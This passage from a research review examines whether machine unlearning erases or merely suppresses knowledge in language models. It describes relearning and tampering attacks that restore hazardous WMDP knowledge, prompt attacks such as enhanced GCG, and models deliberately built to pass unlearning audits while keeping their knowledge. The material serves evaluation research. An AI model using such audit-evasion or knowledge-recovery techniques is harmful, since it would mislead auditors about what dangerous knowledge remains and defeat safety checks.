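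A tester can also recover knowledge without changing the prompt. Many tests record only the model's most probable answer, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) credits Scholten and colleagues with showing that random sampling of answers can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge. The gated model from the previous section shows why. Suppose training leaves the gate half open, at g = 0.5. The most probable answer is still "I don't know", at about 92%, but the correct birth year now has a probability of 4.6%, and each wrong year has 0.03%. In 50 samples, the correct year will appear 2.3 times on average, and all 99 wrong years together 1.5 times, so a tester can look for the year that repeats. A single appearance would prove little, since a model without this knowledge will also produce the right year if sampled often enough.

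Each of these tests can detect knowledge only through the route it probes. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* compares several audits on models with secrets planted in different ways, and every audit misses at least one secret. The audit that checks whether a model has stopped producing the deleted content detects almost none of the secrets.

### Scores that need something to compare them with

Some testers look for traces of the training texts themselves. They use membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. They usually summarise the results with the AUC, which is how often the test scores a random deleted text above a random comparison text. An AUC of 0.5 means the test cannot separate the two groups, and evaluators commonly take this as a sign of forgetting.

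Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, applied such a test to models that had not been trained on the deleted texts. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. On a collection of book excerpts, the retrained models should have scored about 0.5, but they scored 0.122 and 0.257 because the test picked up a difference between the deleted books and the comparison books. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the second model's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They did not repeat this check on the other model.

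A score near 0.5 can be just as misleading. On a collection of research abstracts where the references did score close to 0.5, Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven strengths. Four gave average scores in the acceptable range, but all four had wrecked the model. Its perplexity on the retained texts, which measures how badly it predicts them, had grown by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. No version they tried of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method passed both their checks for forgetting and their checks for preserved ability. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *SMI* that unlearned texts and texts the model never saw differ in its internal features, so a failed membership test does not imply forgetting.

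After unlearning, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, may leave a fact out of its answer but still write it in the reasoning. The gap between how often the fact appears in the reasoning and how often it appears in the answer is another doubtful measure of knowledge hidden in the weights. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this measure in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They taught a 7-billion-weight model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and used NPO to suppress the phrases in its answers. When a prompt supplied the first six tokens of a phrase, the full phrase appeared in 60% of answers and 83% of reasoning traces, a gap of 23 percentage points.

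They then kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence. The phrase now appeared in only 37% of answers, and in 20% when the reasoning was empty. In a second training run, the same replacement raised the rate to almost 100%. On another model the gap was −92 points, because the model often wrote the author's biography outside the markers that should enclose its reasoning, and the scoring program recorded the reasoning as empty. The size and even the sign of the gap therefore depend on how testers generate the text and separate the reasoning from the answer, so a positive gap can't establish whether there is hidden memorisation.

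The individual outputs are better evidence than the gap. The prompt contained only the first six tokens of each phrase, and Li, Fan and Zhuang chose phrases that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text. Unless those tokens are enough to guess the rest, a model that completes most of the phrases, in either its reasoning or its answer, still has them in its weights.

### Forty-five models, each with a retrained reference

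Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran the most thorough check so far of what behavioural tests can detect. They used nine small open models from five families, each with five random seeds, making 45 cases. In each case, they created the base model by teaching the starting model eight invented facts, four to be forgotten later and four to be kept. They created the retrained reference by repeating the training without the four facts to be forgotten. They then applied several removal methods at various settings, which produced 820 unlearned models.

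They measured knowledge by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right answer. The loss is measured in nats, and lowering it by one nat makes that probability about 2.7 times as high.

Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches the retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that this measure favours models that still know the facts. When they asked about the forgotten facts in new phrasings, the models that had looked adequate had losses averaging 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO had mostly suppressed the phrasings they trained on.

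Yang and Yeung's alternative is a screen that uses only new phrasings. It has four steps.

1. For each forgotten fact, subtract the starting model's loss from the unlearned model's loss.
2. Do the same for a set of similar invented facts that neither model ever learned.
3. Rank all these differences together.
4. Reject the unlearned model if the differences for the forgotten facts are significantly lower than the others.

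The subtraction accounts for some facts being easier to predict than others. Testing the unlearned model on both sets of facts also prevents general damage from being mistaken for forgetting, because damage raises the loss on both.

Yang and Yeung tested the screen with phrasings reserved for this purpose. It rejected the base model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. In the main experiment it rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. The screen is easy to pass, and passing does not necessarily mean a model lost the facts. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed came as close to the never-learned level as repeated retrainings typically come to one another.

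A second check, the reacquisition test, worked less well. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forgotten facts, then compares it with the base model on retained facts and general text. If the removal damaged other knowledge, that damage should remain after the model relearns the forgotten facts. The test measures this damage, but it does not show whether the forgotten facts were still in the weights, because the tester supplies them.

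Yang and Yeung set a fixed limit on the remaining difference. The base model exceeded it in 31 of 45 cases, and the retrained reference in 38. Much of the difference came from the extra training, which changes any model, and the difference grew with the number of training steps. With the shortest training, three of the five families stayed within the limit, but one family never did. When Yang and Yeung combined this test with the screen and a fixed limit on the loss for retained facts, the reference passed all three in only one case.

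They then set new limits based on how the reference and the base model performed, allowing for the variation between repeated retrainings. Thirty-eight unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. But 29 of the 38 came from the family with the loosest limits, because its retrainings varied most. With the strictest family's limits applied to every family, only four models passed. The limits also require a retrained reference, so a developer of a large model could not use them.

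### How many facts does the screen need?

With too few facts, the screen cannot reject any model, however much knowledge it retains. Suppose there are m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones. If the model treats both kinds alike, every ranking of the m + n differences is equally likely. The most suspicious ranking puts all m forgotten facts at the bottom. Its probability, 1/C(m+n, m), is the smallest p-value the test can give, where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n.

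A tester who screens many models will also reject some by chance. Yang and Yeung use a standard correction, due to Holm, under which the most significant result among K models counts only if its probability is at most α/K. Here α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. The screen can therefore reject a model only if

C(m+n, m) ≥ K/α

With m = n = 4, the left side is 70. With 20 models and α = 0.05, the right side is 400. A version of the screen with these numbers rejected none of the 820 models. The version that rejected 498 used 16 never-learned facts instead of four, which raises the left side to 4,845.

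Extra never-learned facts are easy to add, because nobody has to train a model on them. They also protect against a loophole in the condition. With four forgotten and 16 never-learned facts, a developer can make it impossible to reject any model by submitting more than 242 for screening together.

### Recognising success without the reference

The screen is based on the assumption that a properly unlearned model should perform as poorly on the forgotten facts as on facts it never learned. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when this kind of comparison is reliable.

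Let τ* be the loss that the retrained reference would have on the forgotten facts. An unlearned model is adequate if its loss on those facts is at least τ* and it is close to the reference by some chosen measure. The tester has several unlearned models to choose from but no reference. The tester knows each model's loss on the forgotten facts and its result on the reacquisition test, as well as the base model's losses on facts it never learned. Let X be this information. By the theorem, under two assumptions given below, there is a rule that uses X to always pick an adequate model if and only if X determines τ* (in identification theory, τ* is then "identified").

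Suppose first that X determines τ*. The tester can calculate τ*, discard every model whose loss is below τ*, and pick the remaining model with the best reacquisition result. Yang and Yeung assume that this model is close to the reference, so it is adequate and the rule works.

Suppose that X does not determine τ*. Then the tester can see the same X in two situations with different τ*. Any rule based on X must pick the same model in both. Yang and Yeung assume that no model is adequate in both, so the rule picks an inadequate model in at least one of them.

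If a fact can't be inferred from the retained data, the tester can find τ* from the average loss on never-learned facts, because the reference should have about the same loss on this fact as on any other it never saw.

This fails for inferable facts. Suppose two developers each remove the WHO's founding year, but only one keeps an article about its fiftieth anniversary. The reference trained with that article has a lower τ*. The article does not change the losses on unrelated never-learned facts, and the two unlearned models may also give the same results. The tester then cannot tell how much forgetting to demand.

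TOFU has this problem because its profiles of invented authors follow predictable patterns. Yang and Yeung found that TOFU's retrained reference has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on new questions about things it never learned. A test that requires a loss of about 8 will therefore reject even a perfect removal, and the screen did reject all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. Such a result is inconclusive, and Yang and Yeung's procedure reports the models as uncertified.

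A tester can sometimes find out in advance whether facts can be inferred from the retained data. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence in the starting model's prompt and measured how far its loss remained above the base model's. In an experiment where they varied how much the retained data revealed, ranking the cases by this estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by the retrained references (rank correlation 0.97). The tester must know which retained texts contain the evidence, and identifying them is much harder in a web-sized training set.

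The theorem's two assumptions are strong, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge. Assuming that no model is adequate in both situations nearly proves the negative half. The positive half depends on the reacquisition test picking out a model close to the reference, but that test mostly measured the effects of extra training. In its favour, among models that passed the screen, the test never picked one made by gradient ascent or NPO in any of the 45 cases. The theorem also applies only to testers limited to the information in X, so someone who can inspect the weights may do better.

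### What an assumption about the method buys

Yang and Yeung also built models to fool their own tests. One was the base model, with its knowledge intact but 10 points subtracted from the score of every token in the answers meant to be forgotten. The screen accepted it in 28 of 45 cases, because it rejects only losses that are too low. The model's loss was usually suspiciously high, and a comparison with the reference caught it. But in 12 cases the penalty happened to put the loss close to the reference's, and the model passed the whole set of behavioural tests. The penalty was the same in every case, so a developer who adjusted it for each model would presumably succeed more often.

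Another model sent every question that named a forgotten subject to the starting model and all other questions to the base model. The screen rejected this model in 35 of 45 cases, because the starting model's losses on the forgotten facts had not changed, while the base model's losses on never-learned facts had drifted during training.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a similar system, with no intention to deceive. The base model drafts each answer. If it assigns the draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, the system discards the draft and has the base model write another with the offending words banned. On the forgotten material, the system's results approach those of the retrained reference for all eleven removal methods tested, even though the base model that writes the answers was trained on the deleted data.

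Yang and Yeung therefore limit their claims to "methods-as-produced", meaning models from a removal method that nobody designed to pass the test. This excludes the model with penalised answers and the one that redirects questions, so the identified set is smaller and passing the test is more informative. In their experiment, about 90 of the 820 unlearned models passed the screen and were also within the retraining variation of the never-learned level. That is 28% of the models that passed, compared with 11% of all the models if none of the rejected ones was that close.

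The assumption is reasonable for a published method that other people apply with its usual settings. It is weaker when a developer tries many settings and keeps whichever passes, because this selects for passing the test even if the developer is honest. The assumption also doesn't rule out model A from the previous section, since ordinary gradient ascent can close A's gate without anyone meaning to fool a tester. Knowing the method therefore helps a tester predict how the model will respond to new phrasings, but showing erasure also requires evidence of what the method does to the weights.

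### The privacy cost of asking

A behavioural audit can reveal information about people whose data the developer was entitled to keep. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a developer who may have carried out only part of a removal, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retained data. The auditor sees only the model's responses, including the probabilities it gives to its answers. They prove that, for a large training set,

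β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′)

apart from terms that shrink as the training set grows. Here α is the chance that the audit passes an incomplete removal, and α′ is the chance that it fails a complete one. (This α is different from the one in the screen.) β is the auditor's advantage over guessing when trying to tell whether a particular person's record is in the retained data. The factor κ is larger when that record affects the model in much the same way as the forget set does.

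The responses that tell an auditor about the forget set's remaining influence also leak information about retained records. A question sensitive to that influence is also sensitive to any retained record that pushes the weights in a similar direction. The auditor could avoid this by choosing questions that no retained record affects, but would have to know the retained records first. Adding noise to the responses weakens both the audit and the leak, and the auditor can make up for it by asking more questions.

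Most records in Tang and colleagues' simulations were barely exposed, but κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed person when the forget set was at most a tenth of the data. An audit with 5% errors of each kind would then give the auditor an advantage of at least 0.18, enough to guess correctly 59% of the time instead of 50%. The risk falls as the forget set grows, so audits of small individual deletion requests reveal the most.

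The proof covers convex models, such as logistic regression, whose training has a single best solution. It does not apply to language models, which are not convex. Tang and colleagues saw the same trend in neural networks trained on shopping records and small images, but they did not test language models, so the size of the leak in those models is unknown.

People whose data a developer deletes may want evidence of the deletion without letting strangers discover that the model once contained their data. Tiwary and colleagues measured the evidence by how clearly a provider with both the base and unlearned models could separate deleted from retained data. They measured the leak by how well an outsider could detect deleted material from the unlearned model's responses. On TOFU, RMU gave the provider clear evidence but also exposed the deletion to outsiders. NPO did well on both measures but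 greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the retained data.

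## Does fine-tuning show whether the knowledge was still there?

Fine-tuning can prove that a model still had knowledge it had stopped expressing, because training on some of the forgotten facts can bring back others. Such tests have shown that most published removal methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 hold up much better, but so far they have been shown to resist only particular kinds of training, and often the knowledge still returns, but more slowly.

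### Why training reveals more than asking

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which asking it questions does not, and the tester observes how the answers change as a result. Models A and B give the same answers before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning affects those answers differently because they depend on different weights in each model.

For a small training step, this dependence has a simple form. Suppose the tester trains the model on question t and then asks question v. Let f(t) and f(v) be the scores the model gives to the correct answers. The step changes f(v) by about

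η · s · (∇f(t) · ∇f(v))

Here η is the learning rate, and s is how strongly training pushes f(t) up. The value of s is close to 1 when the model gives the right answer almost no probability. The gradient ∇f lists how much the score f would change with each weight. The product of the two lists is large when the same weights control both answers. Asking the model questions reveals f but not ∇f.

In model A, opening the gate in front of the table of birth years adds 10 points to every correct year, so the gate contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the product for any two people. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on one person's year adds about 10 points to another person's correct year. Model B has no table, so nothing links one person's year to another's.

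The facts in the final questions must differ from the facts in the training examples. If the tester trained A and B on all 100 birth years and then asked for the same 100, both models would answer correctly, and the test would show only that models can learn. Some researchers instead measure how quickly a model relearns the facts, on the theory that it relearns faster if it still has them. Deeb and Roger object that this needs a baseline, because relearning in 50 steps is fast only if a model without the facts would take longer.

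The two groups of facts must also be independent. If one person in the training examples is the twin of another in the final questions, a model that learns the first birth year can work out the second.

### Splitting the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger built a test that meets both requirements. They randomly divide the forgotten facts into a set T, which the tester may train on, and a set V, which the tester may only ask about. The test has four steps.

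1. Apply the removal method to all the facts, in both T and V.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
3. Measure its accuracy on V.
4. Give the original model the same fine-tuning and measure its accuracy on V.

The recovery rate is the accuracy from step 3 divided by the accuracy from step 4.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and four sets of facts. The first set asks for the years of major events in the 20th century. The second comes from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, whose subjects they grouped so that the groups share little information. The third is a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions, because several questions in the original rely on the same fact and others test a skill. The fourth pairs randomly generated names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Each set had five parts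 of 157 facts. Four parts formed T, and the fifth was V.

Deeb and Roger used RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, as removal methods. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%. They removed the facts with plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

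For all three sets of facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Sampling error could move an accuracy by at most about 5.5 percentage points. Stronger removal did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained questions to 25%, the model had high accuracy on the held-out years after retraining on T.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four choices. A model that guesses at random would score 25%, which gives it a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which restores roughly four fifths of the original model's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge therefore still came back after training on other facts.

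RMU still had a high recovery rate on the random birthdays, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers fell below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so retraining brought back little after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They tried only one set of this kind, but the result suggests that a method that passes TOFU may still fail on facts from a model's original training.

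### Hiding facts on purpose

The split-fact test could miss knowledge if a model suppressed each fact separately, for example if model A had a gate for each person. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case of this kind, in which they knew the facts were still in the weights.

They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught the model random birthdays until it answered 98% correctly. The new knowledge therefore had to be in the first half. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, so the removal procedure could not alter the stored birthdays. They also trained the model to keep other random birthdays, so that training favored suppressing particular people's birthdays over suppressing birthdays in general.

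Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Fine-tuning on T quickly brought accuracy on the held-out forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The test therefore detected suppression where suppression was certain. It is less clear that the test would detect suppression in a model that had learned to suppress facts in some other way, and Deeb and Roger have the same reservation.

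They also tried the test on RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after trying many more training settings than usual. A tester who had stopped earlier might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning sometimes restores knowledge even when the training examples are unrelated to it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities. Their paper, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, concludes that existing removal methods are not much more robust than ordinary safety training. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must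 still have been in the weights.

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with a different method. They tried to remove 100 little-known historical facts about subjects such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars from a 3-billion-weight Llama model. For 76% of the facts, the original model correctly answered at least one of several versions of the question. Gradient difference reduced this to 2%, but fine-tuning on unrelated data then raised it to 51%.

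In the same experiment, an RMU model rose only from 12% to 14%. This is weak evidence of erasure, because other experiments recovered most of what RMU had hidden. Deeb and Roger did so by training on related facts, and Łucki and colleagues did so on another model by training on a few unrelated examples. Different training data can undo different kinds of suppression, so a failed attempt with one dataset gives little reason to expect failure with another.

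### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on a larger scale. They applied eight removal methods to the biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B and saved the model at eight points during removal with each method. Including one model released by other researchers, they had a total of 65 models.

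They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The table shows results for the best version from each unlearning method, judged by how much biology knowledge it lost and how much general ability it kept. Scores are the fraction of WMDP biology questions the model answered correctly, and guessing would score 0.25. The last column shows how well the model converses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

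| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
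| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces, had the best overall score for unlearning. It would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only with prompts, since the best prompt attack raised the model's test score by two points, leaving it with about 7% of the base model's margin over guessing. The best tampering attack restored 91% of that margin.

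Fine-tuning did this with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples per attack. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the exception, but its conversation score shows that it had badly damaged the model, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable.

Unlike Deeb and Roger, Che and colleagues did not split the facts into T and V. Some of their fine-tuning used biology papers, including papers from the forget set, so the model could have learned some answers during the test. A single fine-tuning step seems unlikely to teach enough biology to explain a 25-point gain, but ruling out teaching altogether requires a control model that was never trained on the facts.

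### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Fine-tuning results are also useful to a developer who will never release the weights. Such a developer worries that a user will find a prompt no tester thought of. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for such prompts and checked whether tampering results could have been used to predict the attacks' success.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually avoided underestimating how much knowledge a prompt attack could recover.

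This is reasonable to expect, because any knowledge that a prompt can bring out is in the weights, and training the model to answer such questions should usually bring it out too. Fine-tuning may also bring out knowledge that no prompt can, as it does in model A. But the five exceptions show that fine-tuning does not set a strict upper limit, since a particular run can miss knowledge that a good prompt would bring out.

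Milder tampering, by deleting weights or fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, recovered less knowledge but was better for ranking the models, because the amount recovered rose and fell with the success of the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting. The correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. All 65 models came from the same base model, so these relationships may differ for models built from others.

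### How hard the tester has to try

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse after tampering. Nobody had tried to remove knowledge from most of these models, so the results are not direct evidence about erasure, but they show how much the outcome of a tampering test depends on the tester's effort.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and considered only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, including five models with added defences against tampering.

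A weaker test could have made a defence called Booster look effective. Against a restricted version of one fine-tuning attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness of one model's answers from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full version, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever settings Booster used. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work on tampering defences, which found that papers proposing a defence often reported that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers had confirmed several hundred at most.

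Limiting how much ability the model can lose makes sense for their purpose, since a model that has forgotten most of what it knew is little help to an attacker. A test for erasure doesn't need the same limit. If fine-tuning ruins a model's grammar and arithmetic but the model then produces 20 correct birth years that it could not have guessed, those birth years had not been erased.

### Do the newest methods erase, or only delay?

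Since 2025, many researchers have designed removal methods specifically to withstand relearning. Their tests differ a good deal in what they can show.

The least informative tests fine-tune the model on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that achieved almost perfect forgetting on part of TOFU, as judged by another language model, but the method did worse after the tester fine-tuned the model on the facts it was meant to forget. A model with the facts fully erased could also learn them from that training, so the result isn't evidence for or against erasure. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, given enough passes through a mixture of forgotten and retained examples, the knowledge eventually returns with every method it tested, and that the question is how fast. But because the training data includes the forgotten examples, some of the return must be ordinary learning.

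Fine-tuning tests are more useful when they include a reference model retrained without the facts, because it shows how fast a model learns them from scratch. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison using the TOFU facts. During fine-tuning, models from its method, DareU, regained the facts more slowly than models from gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know", but faster than the retrained reference learned them. The remaining difference from the reference suggests that DareU left some of the knowledge in the model.

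Slow relearning can also be a sign of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little because the removal procedure had badly damaged their general behaviour, which made them look resistant. Teaching the model something new is a good way to check for this damage. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) does so with a news-classification task. Its addition to existing methods, called UMU, reduced but did not eliminate the return of forgotten knowledge under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. It also made the new task easier to learn, so the models had not just become harder to train.

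#### JensUn

Singh and colleagues tested their own method, JensUn, on the historical facts. JensUn trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions from the forget set, using a loss function that makes gentle corrections at first so that the model keeps more of its general ability. They ran it for 200 steps on one copy of the model and for 400 on another. The copies then answered 0% and 1% of the forget-set questions, so they behaved almost identically on them.

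After fine-tuning on the retained questions, the score of the copy with 200 steps of removal rose to 23%, while that of the copy with 400 steps rose to only 3%. Many of the facts were evidently still in the first copy. The 3% result doesn't show whether the extra 200 steps erased the facts from the second copy or suppressed them more thoroughly.

A harder test gives some reason to suspect suppression. Singh and colleagues took a model trained to forget with JensUn, fine-tuned it on the forgotten questions from two of the five historical subjects, and asked about the other three. It correctly answered 5% of those questions after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The answers were names, dates and places that a model would rarely guess. If the fine-tuning did not supply them, some had survived the removal, and longer training was bringing back more. The 15% is still far below the original 76%,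 so JensUn is much harder to reverse than gradient difference, but this does not show that the facts are gone.

#### Changing the less prominent features

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results on held-out facts. It first explains why knowledge comes back. When a model reads text from the forget set, its activations vary a lot in a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly in many others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that older removal methods mostly change the dominant components. Fine-tuning then reverses those changes, often by more than 90%.

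They derive an approximate formula for how much of a change comes back:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

σ² is the variance of the activations in one direction, T is the number of training steps (not the set of facts), and c is a positive constant. Suppose 10 steps reverse 90% of the change in some dominant direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 10 steps reverse about 2%, and a 90% reversal takes 1,000 steps. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore directs the removal towards the minor components.

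Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's split, with 80% of the facts in T and 20% in V. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for another 8-billion-weight Llama model. It compares RMU with the version of MCU that adds two earlier techniques.

| Facts | Original model | RMU | RMU after training on T | MCU | MCU after training on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
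| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After training on T, the RMU model had 91% of the original model's margin over guessing on cybersecurity. The MCU model had 20% on cybersecurity and 4% on biology. The MCU models lost little general knowledge, scoring between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original. Xiao and colleagues also found an improvement on models from two other families.

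Erasure would produce roughly these figures under this test, but so would thorough suppression, and the explanation behind MCU fits suppression at least as well. According to the formula, training eventually reverses a change in any direction with some variance, and MCU succeeds by choosing directions where this takes longer. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the minor components differ between examples, so training on T gives no consistent signal about how to restore V. If they are right, even long training on T will fail because T is the wrong training data, and an attacker who could change the weights in another way might still succeed.

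The result also depends on how many dominant directions the method is set to leave alone. The biology score after training on T was 36.7% with two directions, and between 24.2% and 26.4% with four to 32. A developer who chose this setting based on the retraining test would be selecting models that pass it. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision, which has revived knowledge in some unlearned models) for future work.

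#### Comparison with a retrained reference

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how a removal method updates the weights, treating each table of weights as a unit instead of adjusting every number separately. They removed a tenth of the TOFU facts from a model, then fine-tuned it on a tenth of the removed facts. They also gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never trained on any of the removed facts, a comparison that the tests of JensUn and MCU lack. They then measured how easily the start of an answer led each model to produce the rest.

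With their updates and NPO, the unlearned model stayed close to the retrained reference throughout the fine-tuning. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because the reference shows how much a model learns from the fine-tuning itself. The result supports a claim of retraining match, at least for this measure and this amount of training. But the model had learned these invented facts by fine-tuning, and two older methods appeared to remove facts of that kind in Deeb and Roger's experiment. It is still unknown whether the method would do as well on knowledge from a model's original training.

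### Testing through a fine-tuning service

An auditor can run the split-fact test without seeing the weights. With a commercial fine-tuning service, the auditor could upload T, have the company train a private copy of the model on it, and then ask the copy about V. The copy's answers are enough to tell model A from model B.

Fine-tuning through such services can undo suppression. Che and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. If an auditor's copy gave correct answers about V, and a model without the knowledge could not have learned them from T, the developer could hardly claim that the knowledge was gone.

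Failing to recover V through a company's fine-tuning service would tell a tester less than failing with access to the weights. Hossain and colleagues note that the company can intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model's safeguards afterwards. It may also screen the training examples, and a screen should block a list of facts about pathogens. These are sensible protections against misuse, but they can also stop an audit from finding knowledge that is still there.

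The auditor may also have little control over the training. In Che and colleagues' tests, only the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched the best prompts, and a service might offer only one kind. *Distance Is Not Enough* found negligible recovery when each training step was very small. An auditor who can't adjust such settings could run a weak test and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was removed.

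One way to find out is to test the service on knowledge that is known to be suppressed. The company could teach a copy of the model some invented birthdays and then suppress them, much as Deeb and Roger did. If the auditor can recover those birthdays through the service, the service can undo at least that kind of suppression. If not, failing to recover the dangerous knowledge through the service is almost no evidence that the knowledge was erased.

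## How can recovered knowledge be told from knowledge the test taught?

A relearning test can make erased knowledge look suppressed if it teaches the model the answers. It can also make suppressed knowledge look erased if the training is too weak or of the wrong kind. A tester can correct for teaching by running the same test on a control model that never saw the forgotten facts. There is no equally general correction for knowledge the test misses, so a failed test shows only that training of that kind and strength did not recover the knowledge.

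### Learning about people the model has never seen

Feng and colleagues checked whether a model could learn about some of TOFU's invented authors by training on others. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and then tested it on authors it had not trained on. Its accuracy on them rose significantly, although the training questions did not describe them.

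Phi-1.5 probably improved partly because TOFU's profiles follow predictable patterns. It may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, develop a theory of when fine-tuning brings out an ability and when it teaches one. They point out that models learn a task's format quickly, which produces an early improvement unrelated to the subject. If an unlearned model had improved as Phi-1.5 did, a tester could easily have concluded that it still knew the authors.

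### Could a prompt contain the answers?

A prompt can also supply information. Enhanced GCG automatically searches for a string of tokens that, when placed before any question about the forgotten subject, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues used it to find 100-token strings that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues argue that such a string is long enough to contain the answers.

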